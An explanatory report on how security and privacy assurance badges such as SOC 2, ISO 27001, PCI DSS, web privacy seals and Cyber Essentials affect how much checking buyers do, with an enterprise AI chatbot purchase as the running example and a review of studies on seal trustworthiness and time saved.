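# When assurance badges reduce buyer diligence in enterprise AI procurement

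## What compliance badges certify and what buyers still have to check

An assurance badge is an attestation or certificate that a supplier obtains from an outside assessor and shows to buyers as evidence of good practice. Companies that sell software to other companies commonly hold at least one of three badges: a SOC 2 report on how they protect customer data, a certificate under the international security standard ISO 27001, or a validation under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Buyer diligence is the checking that buyers do themselves, which includes sending questionnaires, reading documents, testing the product and monitoring it after the purchase. Displacement is the reduction in buyer diligence that a badge causes.

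A company that wants its customer-service staff to use ChatGPT Enterprise to answer queries can get two relevant documents through OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. One is a SOC 2 report for the year from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, and the other is an ISO 27001 certificate for ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the API, the interface through which other software calls OpenAI's models. OpenAI also has a PCI DSS validation, but only for the components of ChatGPT that support delegated payments. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products and their coverage under SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a related privacy standard. Two of the products, ChatGPT Business and the agent platform OpenAI Presence, are ticked for only two of the three. Anthropic also separates its products, with one list of badges for commercial products, which includes ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI,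 and another page for consumer products.

Many buyers apparently check little beyond the badge. The security consultancy NCC Group wrote in *When assessing a third-party, is a SOC 2 report enough?* (2020) that many organisations accept SOC 2 reports in place of their own assessments, rarely read them fully and often stop at the first page. This is informed testimony, but NCC Group gave no figures and sells help with supplier assessments. Better evidence is scarce. In *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services*, Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues (2025) described academic research on SOC 2 as rare and listed how users verify a report's quality among the subjects still to study.

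### SOC 2

SOC 2 replaced SAS 70, a standard that buyers had come to use well beyond its purpose. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued SAS 70 in 1992 for auditors reporting on suppliers whose work could affect their customers' financial statements. Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* recounts how suppliers came to advertise themselves as "SAS 70 certified" for security, although SAS 70 had no set criteria and the supplier chose which controls the auditor would examine. (A control is a safeguard that a company operates, such as a regular review of who has access to a database.) SOC 2 added fixed criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

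The supplier still chooses which categories its report covers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, chose only security for its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). OneTrust (2025), which sells privacy-management software, chose security, availability and confidentiality, but not privacy. OpenAI's report covers every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Of the five categories, processing integrity is the most relevant to a buyer worried about wrong answers from a chatbot, but even it would not test whether the model's answers to customers are true.

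SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a single day. METR's Type 1 report covers August 1, 2025. Its auditor signed it in mid-December and assumed, in giving the opinion, that the controls worked. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests the controls over a period. OneTrust's auditor, Schellman, covered twelve months and recorded each test beside its result. For example, to check that new staff acknowledge the employee handbook, Schellman inspected the acknowledgements of a sample of people hired during the year and noted no exceptions.

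A SOC 2 audit produces an attestation, which is an auditor's written opinion on the supplier's own description of its controls. Boritz and colleagues stress that this is not a certificate, and there is no pass mark. The opinion can be clean, qualified because some controls fell short, or adverse, and the auditor can also decline to give one. A supplier with a qualified opinion can therefore say it "has a SOC 2 report", just as a supplier with a clean one can. Buyers have to read the report to tell the difference, but NCC Group found that many organisations never ask for the full report.

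Only certified public accountants may issue SOC 2 reports. The supplier hires and pays the accountant and also decides which parts of its system are examined. METR, for example, excluded its developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. There may be good reasons for such exclusions, but Zeltser points out that suppliers have an incentive to leave out their weakest processes, and that auditors who work fast and keep clients happy win repeat business. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, quotes practitioners who see the same pressure, with software vendors promising "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Those vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible.

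A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but it covers a past period and becomes less informative as that period recedes. A company that buys ChatGPT Enterprise in early December 2026 will have a report whose coverage ended five months earlier. Deloitte (2025) calls this gap the bridge period. Suppliers usually cover it with a bridge letter that reports any material changes. According to the audit firm Linford & Co, the supplier's management writes this letter, so it adds no outside assurance.

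### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is a standard for information security management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find and deal with its security risks. Certification is an accredited body's decision that the system meets this published standard. The organisation defines which products, sites and teams the system covers, then pays a certification body to audit it. *Description of the Certification Procedure*, from the German certifier TÜV NORD CERT, sets out a first stage that evaluates the documentation and a second-stage audit before the certificate is issued. According to ISOQAR's *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained*, the auditor verifies that the organisation is "actually doing what it says" in its documented system, and that the system conforms to the standard.

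The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns in each of the two years after certification, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes these visits as snapshots that test the standard's core clauses and only a sample of the detailed security controls. The certified organisation also pays for these visits, according to the certifier Amtivo's list of costs.

The certificate gives the buyer much less detail than a SOC 2 report. It shows the scope, the standard and the dates, but no test results. A careful buyer also asks for the statement of applicability, in which the supplier lists the controls it has adopted and justifies those it has left out.

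### PCI DSS

PCI DSS sets security requirements for organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data, and for suppliers that can affect the security of that data. SecurityMetrics' *PCI DSS Compliance for Service Providers FAQ* gives the example of a company that manages a shop's firewalls but never handles card numbers. The shop must either get proof that the firewall company meets the relevant requirements or include that company in its own assessment.

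Suppliers usually prove PCI DSS compliance with an Attestation of Compliance. The supplier defines the assessed environment within the standard's rules and pays any outside assessor. Some suppliers assess themselves and use the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Attestation of Compliance for SAQ D* (2024), where they list the offices, data centres and other facilities in scope. Because a self-assessment has no outside assessor, a buyer should check who did the assessment before treating the document as an assurance badge.

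Of the three schemes, PCI DSS leaves the buyer with the most explicit duties. In *How are third-party service providers (TPSPs) expected to demonstrate PCI DSS compliance*, the PCI Security Standards Council expects suppliers to provide evidence that their assessment covered the services the customer uses. Under its *What evidence is a TPSP expected to provide to customers*, customers may ask for relevant sections of the underlying report, and suppliers must tell them which requirements each side is responsible for. Customers must keep a list of these suppliers and verify their status every year (WithPCI, a guide to the standard), so an attestation is good for about twelve months.

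### Customer-side controls, carve-outs and residual risk

All three badges leave part of the work to others, and the largest share often falls to the customer. Customer-side controls, which SOC 2 reports call complementary user entity controls, are safeguards that the customer must run for the supplier's controls to work. For example, OpenAI cannot know that a customer's employee has resigned, so the customer has to close that person's account. LTG (2026), a supplier of workplace-learning software, asserts in its SOC 2 report that its controls met their aims for the year to March 2026 if customers applied the controls that LTG's design assumed. The conclusion does not hold for customers that did not apply them. Allstream, a telecoms company, tells customers in its *PCI DSS 3.2.1 Service Provider Responsibility Matrix* (2022) that using its services "does not relieve the Customer of ultimate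 responsibility" for their own compliance.

METR and OneTrust both state that they can meet their main commitments without any customer-side controls. These statements cover only the suppliers' commitments, not the customer's security as a whole. METR's report also includes advice that each user evaluate its own controls together with METR's.

A carve-out excludes a supplier's subcontractors from an audit report. METR runs its platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which METR's auditor did not examine. AWS is responsible for the physical security of the data centres and the destruction of old hardware, and the auditor's opinion on METR is based on the assumption that AWS does both. Under the alternative, the inclusive method, the auditor tests the subcontractor too. The supplier's management chooses between the two methods, according to an AICPA comparison in a submission to the US Department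 of Labor (2022). Carve-outs are normal and often sensible, since AWS has its own SOC 2 reports and METR reviews one every year. But the customer is then relying on METR's reading of the AWS report, and has to get that report to learn about the data centres.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the supplier's assessed controls are applied. Mannepalli (2025), in *SOC 2 Reports*, describes the case of Twilio, a communications company with a SOC 2 Type 2 report in 2022. Attackers sent its employees deceptive text messages, got passwords from some of them, and reached internal systems and customer data. Such a breach does not prove that the auditor was careless. In its report on OneTrust, Schellman offers "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance" and warns that people make mistakes and that others find ways around controls.

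### When it makes sense to skip a check

Checking costs money, and a buyer that repeats every test an auditor has already done is wasting some of it. Whether to make a particular check depends on four quantities: the chance p that the supplier has a certain defect, the chance d that the check would catch it, the loss L that the defect would cause the buyer, and the cost c of the check. The check is worth making if

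p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss the check prevents on average. Suppose the chance of a defect is 10%, a defect would cause a $400,000 loss, and a $5,000 check catches half of all defects. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.50 × $400,000 = $20,000, four times the cost, so the buyer should check. The table changes one input at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | p | L | Expected saving | Decision at c = $5,000 |
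|---|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 10% | $400,000 | $20,000 | Check |
| Badge covers the defect | 2% | $400,000 | $4,000 | Skip |
| Badge covers the defect, but the audit was weak | 5% | $400,000 | $10,000 | Check |
| Badge covers the defect, larger loss | 2% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | Check |
| Defect lies outside the badge's scope | 10% | $400,000 | $20,000 | Check |

With a loss of $400,000, the break-even point is a 2.5% chance of a defect, so a badge justifies skipping this check only if it brings the chance below that. If reading the scope pages of a SOC 2 report takes $200 of staff time and has the same 50% chance of revealing a mismatch with the product on order, it pays for itself whenever the chance of a mismatch is above 0.1%. Hardly any badge makes a mismatch that unlikely, so the scope pages are almost always worth reading.

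The rule is simplified in that it assumes a buyer who finds the defect avoids the whole loss. It also assumes the buyer cares only about averages, though a small firm may sensibly pay extra to avoid a loss that would ruin it. The rule counts only the buyer's own loss, so a contract that makes the supplier pay lowers L and gives the buyer less reason to check. The hardest number to find is p, because a badge does not come with a defect rate.

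Even so, the rule separates two kinds of displacement. In the ChatGPT purchase, the buyer might drop its own review of how OpenAI controls staff access to customer data, because a Type 2 auditor has tested those controls. If the audit was sound, this is efficient displacement. Across a market, 500 customers making the same $5,000 check would spend $2.5 million to learn much the same thing, and Boritz and colleagues list relief from customers' on-site visits among the reasons suppliers seek a report. But if the same badge also leads the buyer to drop its plan to test whether the chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds, the displacement is harmful, because the dropped check covered a risk that the badge did not. The SOC 2 examination did not lower that risk, so p is still 10% and the buyer has given up a $20,000 benefit to save $5,000. Displacement is also harmful when a control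 appears in the report but nobody properly tested it, which is the concern behind the allegations against the compliance vendor Delve.

To show displacement of either kind, a researcher would need to compare what the same buyers check for suppliers with and without a badge, or before and after a supplier obtains one. The evidence would point to efficient displacement if buyers dropped only the checks that overlap with the badge's scope and suppliers with the badge had few defects of those kinds. It would point to harmful displacement if buyers also cut back on product tests, subcontractor reviews or checks of their own account settings, and those gaps led to losses.

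A breach at a badged supplier is, by itself, little evidence that the auditor or the buyer made a mistake. If each of 1,000 suppliers has a 2% chance of a defect, about 20 will have one even if every auditor did good work and every buyer skipped only redundant checks. An investigator has to find out whether the cause was within the scope of the assessment and whether a check the buyer skipped would have caught it. Boritz and colleagues list the causes of incidents at companies with SOC 2 reports as a topic for future research.

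## Web privacy seals: who buys a badge and how people respond to it

Web seals are logos that websites display to show that an outside body has approved their privacy or security practices. They are simpler than the badges companies look at when they buy software, and researchers have tested both the websites that carry them and the people who see them. The best-known privacy seals were TRUSTe, launched in 1997, and BBBOnline, which the Better Business Bureau launched in 1999. To get a seal, a website typically wrote a privacy policy, filled in a questionnaire about its practices and sent both to the seal organisation for approval (Moores, 2005, *Do Consumers Understand the Role of Privacy Seals in E-Commerce?*).

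### Were sites with seals safer?

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the economist Edelman (2009) combined the two organisations' membership lists with a list of about 529,000 popular websites from a large US internet provider. He judged each site's trustworthiness using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tests websites automatically. SiteAdvisor enters a fresh email address into each form it finds and counts the messages that arrive. It also installs the programs a site offers and scans them for spyware, software that secretly monitors the user. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

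| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, although the great majority still passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

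Edelman used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out when a seal should reassure a visitor. It should do so only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

The TRUSTe seal, by contrast, was more common on untrustworthy sites (50 of 13,198, or about 0.38%) than on trustworthy ones (874 of 516,183, or about 0.17%). A visitor who knew these figures and saw the seal should have raised their estimate of p, the chance of a defect.

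Edelman used regressions, which estimate the link between two things while holding others constant, to check whether popularity or type of site explained the gap. After he controlled for traffic and for .com and .org addresses, the TRUSTe seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. Because complex sites give SiteAdvisor more to test, he repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The link was weaker but still statistically significant. These fairly crude controls don't distinguish a bank's sign-up form from that of a site promising free gifts, so the seal may not have been a bad sign in every line of business.

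BBBOnline's privacy seal did better, but the numbers are small. SiteAdvisor found three untrustworthy sites among the 287 with the seal, compared with about seven expected at the general rate. The difference was not statistically significant in the regressions. Industry sources attributed the better result to BBBOnline's more detailed evaluation of applicants, who also had to join a local Better Business Bureau, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on self-assessments.

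Few sites held the stricter seals. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants. CPA WebTrust came from the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, and required an estimated 50 to 100 hours of an accountant's time. According to Moores, it had about 40 recipients in October 2004, when TRUSTe had around 1,300.

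### Why a lax badge attracts the wrong suppliers

Edelman attributes the TRUSTe result to adverse selection, the tendency of a lax badge to attract the suppliers that most need to look trustworthy. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year (all figures here are invented). A famous retailer that visitors already trust would gain only $2,000 from the seal, so it does not apply. A site that collects email addresses and sells them to spammers would gain $20,000, because few visitors would give it their addresses otherwise. The site can get the seal by lying if the certifier only reads the questionnaire. But if the certifier tests what happens to the addresses, the site has no reason to apply, because it would have to give up the business that makes the seal worth buying.

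Certifiers have a short-term reason to be lax. As Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, they are paid for each certificate they issue and get nothing for rejecting an applicant. By Edelman's account, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years and had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

Edelman suggests that sites still pay for such a seal because some visitors are slow to learn that it is worthless. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe and gave the seal a good name, from which dubious sites could later profit. SiteAdvisor rated none of TRUSTe's 28 members from January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 2.2% of its 319 members from January 1999 and 3.4% of its 1,554 members from January 2006. The last figure is lower than the 5.4% for popular sites, apparently because it covers the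 whole membership list. The trend fits the theory, but Edelman had to apply recent ratings to old membership lists, so a site that behaved badly in 1999 and later reformed would count as trustworthy throughout.

### TRUSTe's reply

In a blog response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. This suggests that TRUSTe did some screening and that some sites improved. It does not answer Edelman's comparison, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still have worse members than average if enough bad sites apply.

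TRUSTe's better argument was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. The privacy seal's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to bundle advertising software with downloads, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman acknowledged this but argued that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. The study does not show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules, but it does show that the seal was a poor guide to spam and spyware. Visitors who relied on the seal to avoid them made the same mistake as a company that treats a SOC 2 report as evidence that a chatbot gives correct answers.

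TRUSTe also addressed four sites that Edelman had named. Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah had left the programme. FunWebProducts had never had a seal and was on TRUSTe's public list because of a database error. Webhancer, which made tracking software, still had its seal and would have to submit its software to a new certification programme. Edelman replied that Maxmoolah had held its seal for more than 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that TRUSTe had apparently also listed six sister sites of FunWebProducts by mistake.

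If all seven of those sites were among the 50 untrustworthy ones, removing them leaves 43 of 917, or 4.7%, which is still nearly twice the rate for sites without the seal. TRUSTe offered no count of its own, so Edelman's main finding stands. In 2014, TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission. The penalty was $200,000, for letting more than 1,000 websites display the seal without adequate checks, according to Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Skeptical?*

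### What security scans missed

Unlike privacy seals, security seals can fairly be judged on whether their sellers find security flaws. *Clubbing Seals* (2014), by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten companies that scanned websites for weaknesses and sold seals for between $84 and $2,388 a year. The researchers built an online shop with 12 deliberate flaws and obtained seals or free trials from eight of the companies. The best scan found five of the 11 flaws that applied to it, and two scans found none. Four missed a textbook case of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands for the site's database into a web request. Three popular scanning tools that website owners can run themselves found five or six of 11 flaws, so the sellers' poor results were partly due to the limits of automated scanning.

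The researchers also asked 1,000 websites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. They spent at most one working day on each site and found severe flaws in seven. In three of the four online shops they analysed, they could order goods or services at prices they chose. One certified shop returned a database error because the researchers' request for permission contained an apostrophe. A sample of nine volunteered sites cannot establish how common such flaws were, but the tests show that a site could keep its seal despite serious, easily found weaknesses.

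In a broader comparison, Van Goethem and colleagues matched 2,238 sites with seals to 2,238 sites without them that were similar in popularity and type. They checked nine outward signs of good or bad security practice, such as settings that protect login cookies. Only three differed significantly, and the sites without seals did better on two of those. These signs are only rough indicators of security, but the results do not suggest that sites with seals were generally safer. They also do not show the clear disadvantage that Edelman found for TRUSTe, so a weak badge can be uninformative without indicating a worse site.

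Visitors had little chance of noticing when a site failed a scan. Most seal providers gave the site a few days to fix the flaw and, if it didn't, made the seal invisible, so the site looked like any other site without a seal.

### How people respond to seals

People often do not know what the logos mean. Moores showed 143 students three real seals and a fake one, "Web Shield", which he made from clip art. Of these students, 42% recognised TRUSTe's seal, 29% recognised BBBOnline's and 15% recognised the fake, about twice as many as recognised CPA WebTrust's. Moores's inference that any official-looking graphic has an equal chance of persuading consumers goes too far, because almost three times as many students recognised TRUSTe's seal as the fake, and recognising a logo is not the same as trusting it. The participants were also students doing a class exercise, although 84% of them had bought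 something online.

Consumers also overestimate what seals cover. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) cites a 2000 study of WebTrust in which 22% of participants believed the seal gave customers absolute protection against fraud, and 59% thought the accountant had approved the site's business practices.

Even so, seals can raise trust. Lins and colleagues list 16 earlier studies of consumers, most of which found a positive effect on trust at least under some conditions. In one of them, Rifon, LaRose and Choi (2005) showed students a seal on an online music shop. According to Lins and colleagues, the seal raised trust but had no significant effect on how likely the students thought the shop was to protect their information. Kim's *Third-Party Certification as an Online Point-of-Purchase Strategy* reports an experiment with 209 undergraduates in which a well-known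 seal raised initial trust in an unfamiliar retailer.

Higher trust does not necessarily mean less caution. LaRose and Rifon (2007), in *Promoting i-Safety*, came closer to measuring caution itself. They gave participants a short, prominent warning about the risks in a website's own privacy policy. The warning made people disclose less about themselves, but not when the site also displayed a privacy seal. This resembles harmful displacement, because the seal did not remove the risks that the policy described. But a consumer ignoring a warning is quite different from a company canceling a security review.

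Lins and colleagues tested whether people become more sceptical when they learn how a seal works. They recruited 757 people in the US to evaluate an invented cloud storage service with an invented seal. A control group saw only the service's website. The others also read one of four versions of a magazine article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and its issuer as credible or not. The reliable seal involved on-site assessments, technical tests and yearly reassessments. Suppliers assessed themselves for the unreliable seal and kept it for six years without another check. The credible issuer was an accredited non-profit, while the other was a young company that regulators had penalised.

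Participants who read a short article saying that both the seal and its issuer were good were significantly less sceptical than the other three groups. Bad news about either one cast doubt on both. The more participants doubted the seal, the less protected they felt, and those who mistrusted the issuer also tended to mistrust the cloud service. The effects were moderate. Which article participants read explained about 9% of the variation in disbelief in the seal. The participants answered a questionnaire about an imaginary product and did not have to buy anything. The article also gave them facts about the seal that real buyers usually have to find themselves.

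### What carries over to companies buying software

The incentives are similar, since software suppliers also pay their assessors. But a Type 2 audit should be harder for a careless supplier to pass than a questionnaire.

Adverse selection may also work differently for SOC 2 reports than for TRUSTe seals. Very few websites had a TRUSTe seal, so 50 bad ones were enough to make the certified group worse than average. If most corporate buyers insist on a SOC 2 report, good suppliers have to get one too, so having one is unlikely to be a bad sign. The weakest suppliers could instead seek out the most lenient auditors. To test this, researchers would need to compare the clients of different auditors on an independent measure of security, like the one Edelman had in SiteAdvisor.

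The experiments on consumers are harder to apply to companies. Consumers glance at a logo, whereas a company can get the full SOC 2 report, read about any failed tests and ask the supplier to explain them. A company also usually has more at stake. The 15% who recognised a fake seal are therefore no guide to how many procurement managers would accept a worthless report. But a buyer that reads only the first page, as NCC Group believes many do, is treating the report much like a seal.

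None of these experiments included professional buyers or auditors, and we found no comparable experiment on either group, although some may exist. Lins and colleagues do cite two studies by Lansing and colleagues (2018 and 2019) on how company decision makers interpret cloud certifications and which assurances matter to them. To test directly whether assurance displaces buyers' own checks, researchers could give procurement staff identical supplier files and add a SOC 2 report to a random half.

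## Cyber Essentials: how much checking a certificate replaces

Cyber Essentials is a security certification scheme that the UK government launched in 2014. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned an evaluation of the scheme, which is one of the few attempts to measure how much checking a certificate replaces among real buyers. It asked organisations how long they spend checking suppliers with and without the certificate. The answers are rough, but they concern the respondents' own suppliers, whereas the experiments on web seals used invented or unfamiliar websites.

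### The certificate and its two levels

Cyber Essentials aims to stop common attacks from the internet, including those by people with little skill who use widely available tools. An organisation needs five technical controls:

- firewalls that expose only necessary network services to the internet
- secure configuration of computers and network devices, with unneeded functions removed
- user access control, so that people can reach only what their role requires
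- protection against malware
- prompt installation of security updates

For the basic certificate, the organisation answers an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it off, and an outside certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's security agency, reports in a brochure that 37,298 basic and 11,950 Plus certificates were issued in the year to March 2025 (NCSC).

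The basic level rests largely on self-assessment, as TRUSTe's seal did. Neither level covers advanced targeted attacks or what a supplier does after a breach.

### How much time buyers said they saved

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) combined a survey of 606 current and former certificate holders with 33 follow-up interviews and a survey of 516 organisations that had never held the certificate. About 60% of the holders spent some time checking suppliers' security. The figures below come from 287 of them.

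| Size of buyer | Respondents | Minutes per uncertified supplier | Saved if supplier has basic certificate | Saved if supplier has Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 287 | 264 | 58 (22%) | 84 (32%) |
| Micro (under 10 staff) | 84 | 216 | 67 (31%) | 78 (36%) |
| Small (10–49) | 83 | 234 | 49 (21%) | 75 (32%) |
| Medium (50–249) | 62 | 324 | 58 (18%) | 107 (33%) |
| Large (250 or more) | 58 | 312 | 50 (16%) | 78 (25%) |

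Only 48% of organisations that check suppliers reported saving any time when a supplier had the basic certificate, and 59% when it had Plus. The averages apparently include those that saved nothing, because 287 is well above the number that reported a saving at either level. If so, the buyers who saved time roughly halved their checking time.

Pye Tait Consulting warns that all these numbers are "broad estimates". Respondents estimated the hours from memory, and the evaluators removed obvious outliers but could not verify the rest. Certification bodies sent the survey link to organisations they had assessed, so the sample was not random. These organisations know the scheme and have paid for it themselves, so they are probably more willing than other buyers to accept a supplier's certificate.

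Micro firms saved about twice the share of time that large firms did, but the gap in time saved is much smaller in absolute terms (67 minutes against 50). Large firms spend longer on each supplier, probably because they ask about more than the five controls, and the certificate doesn't cover those extra questions. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since the sample included only 58 large and 84 micro firms.

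The larger saving for Plus is mildly reassuring because it suggests that buyers notice how thorough an assessment was, which they must do if certificates are to replace their own checks efficiently. In the interviews, one organisation said it looked for Plus as a minimum because outside testing let it ask fewer questions. Another gave suppliers no credit for a certificate based on self-assessment.

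Of 594 certificate holders, 76% said the certificate reduced the burden of proving their security to customers, although 17% said it did so only to a limited extent. Cafcass, which advises English family courts on children's welfare, said the certificate could spare it questionnaires that took up to four hours.

### Evidence that checking did not shrink

A minority of the interviewees said that customers' questionnaires were no shorter for certified suppliers. One large company had never received a questionnaire that let it skip questions because it was certified. Some customers, especially overseas, had not heard of the scheme or wanted ISO 27001 instead. Pye Tait Consulting recommended guidance to help buyers identify which of their questions the certificate already covers. Sending a certified supplier the full questionnaire is therefore not always a sign of careful buying, since some of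 the questions repeat checks an assessor has already made.

Over half of the interviewees said the scheme's controls had also prompted them to increase security checks on their suppliers, for example by insisting on malware protection or multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. These buyers had met the standard themselves and wanted their suppliers to meet it too.

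Both effects can occur in the same company. Suppose a buyer used to check ten uncertified suppliers a year at 264 minutes each, or 44 hours. After joining the scheme, it checks fifteen suppliers, all with the basic certificate, at 206 minutes each. It now spends more than 51 hours a year on checks, even though it spends less time on each supplier. The evaluation measured time per supplier but not total time, so it cannot show whether the scheme reduced checking overall.

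Of 315 organisations that answered, only 8% had noticed fewer cyber incidents since using Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risk, while 35% had not and 57% could not tell. This is weak evidence about whether the scheme reduces incidents, because buyers often don't learn of incidents at their suppliers. Organisations interviewed for the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows medium and large businesses and larger charities, suspected that suppliers kept some incidents quiet.

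### Was the saved time well saved?

Whether it is efficient or harmful for buyers to drop questions for certified suppliers depends partly on which questions they drop, but the evaluation recorded only time, in minutes. One large company in the interviews asks its suppliers about staff training, background checks, access control, encryption, patching, data location and physical security. Cyber Essentials covers access control and patching, so dropping those questions for a certified supplier could be efficient. Dropping the question about data location would be harmful, because the certificate doesn't cover it.

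Even for the topics it covers, the certificate justifies dropping questions only if it makes defects rare enough. In an illustrative case, the dropped questions would take 58 minutes of staff time costing £48 and catch half of all defects, and a defect would cost the buyer £10,000. By the decision rule from the first section, skipping the questions then saves money on average only when the chance of a defect is below about 1%.

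There is good evidence that the five controls work when organisations use them. Pye Tait Consulting cites two studies by Such and colleagues. The 2015 study examined 200 vulnerabilities exploitable from the internet and found that the controls mitigated 99% of them. The 2019 study looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms and found that the controls fully mitigated 69% of the 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one firm, and partly mitigated another 29%. However, a buyer sees only a certificate, and neither study shows how many certified suppliers keep the controls working all year.

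### Insurance claims and the selection problem

The most quoted evidence on certified organisations comes from insurance. According to the NCSC's review for 2023, which Pye Tait Consulting cites, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than organisations that had the same policy but no certificate. A minister put the figure at 92% in a speech the following year (UK government, 2024).

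The comparison is between different organisations with the same insurance policy. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in a given year, careless firms have a 5% chance, and all the careful firms but none of the careless ones get certified. Certified firms would then be 80% less likely to claim even if certification had no effect. The evaluation gives some reason to suspect this kind of selection. When asked how fully they would have put each control in place if they had never been certified, users gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. Pye Tait Consulting cautions that users may have rated themselves too generously.

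Careful firms may be more likely to get certified, which is a serious problem for the argument that certification prevents attacks. This selection effect matters less to a buyer deciding whether to skip a check, who only needs to know whether certified suppliers are safer, whatever the reason. Selection can make a certificate informative in either direction, and sites with the TRUSTe seal were less trustworthy than those without it. But insurance claims record the supplier's own losses, and a supplier could avoid costly incidents and still expose a customer's data.

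The certificate may become less informative as more buyers demand it. In the evaluation, 35% of users gave a contractual requirement as their main reason for first getting certified, and another 17% gave a customer's requirement. The government has required the certificate for certain central government contracts since 2014, and the NCSC now asks large companies to make it a minimum requirement across their supply chains. In a joint statement published by the UK government, several leading banks and building societies agreed to expand its use among their suppliers and listed "streamlining the due diligence process" among their aims. As these requirements spread, careless suppliers will need the certificate too. Its value to buyers will depend on whether the assessment makes those suppliers improve or rejects them.

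One case suggests that demanding certification can force firms to improve their security. A large wealth management company asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and the NCSC reports that security incidents fell by around 80%. Because the company asked the whole network, the fall is less likely to be due to careful firms volunteering for certification. But there was no comparison group, and the company may well have tightened other security measures at the same time.

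Selection can also make certified firms look worse than they are, because organisations often improve their security after an attack. In the longitudinal survey, organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were 2.5 times as likely to gain the full set of five controls by their next interview as to lose it. For organisations with no incident, the ratio was 1.1. Comparing past incidents at firms with and without the controls could therefore make the controls appear to increase the risk of attack.

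*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, a study of Israeli firms, addressed this problem with an instrumental variable, a factor that leads some firms to adopt controls without otherwise affecting their chance of an attack. The instrument came from survey questions about a cybersecurity directive. After this correction, firms with more controls were less likely to suffer an incident. This strengthens the case for the controls, but the study did not test certificates.

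### Do firms with ISO 27001 have fewer breaches?

Research on ISO 27001 has mostly measured how certification affects the certified companies, not how much checking it saves their buyers. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen review the earlier studies in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026) and call the findings mixed. Tejay and Shoraka (2011) found no significant share-price reaction when 32 US companies announced their certification, and Hsu and colleagues (2016) found no benefit among 25 certified firms in Europe and the United States. Deane and colleagues (2019) found a positive share-price reaction across 111 announcements. Podrecca and colleagues (2022) linked certification to higher profitability and labour productivity at 143 US-listed firms.

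None of these results shows that certified firms have fewer breaches. A share price reflects what investors expect, and investors may welcome a certificate simply because it helps the company win customers. Garg and colleagues (2025) did study breaches, but they asked whether certification softened a breach's effect on the share price.

Pandey's thesis compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches. This comes closer to showing whether certification prevents breaches, but it can't settle the question because the sample leaves out organisations that avoided a breach. For example, if 10 of the 40 organisations were certified, the certificate would look protective if half of all similar organisations held it, and harmful if only a tenth did. A proper test would match certified and uncertified organisations by size, industry and earlier incidents, then count breaches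 in both groups over the following years.

A buyer should not assume that a supplier with ISO 27001 meets all five Cyber Essentials controls. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because ISO 27001 lets an organisation choose its controls based on its own risk assessment.

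### How many buyers check suppliers at all

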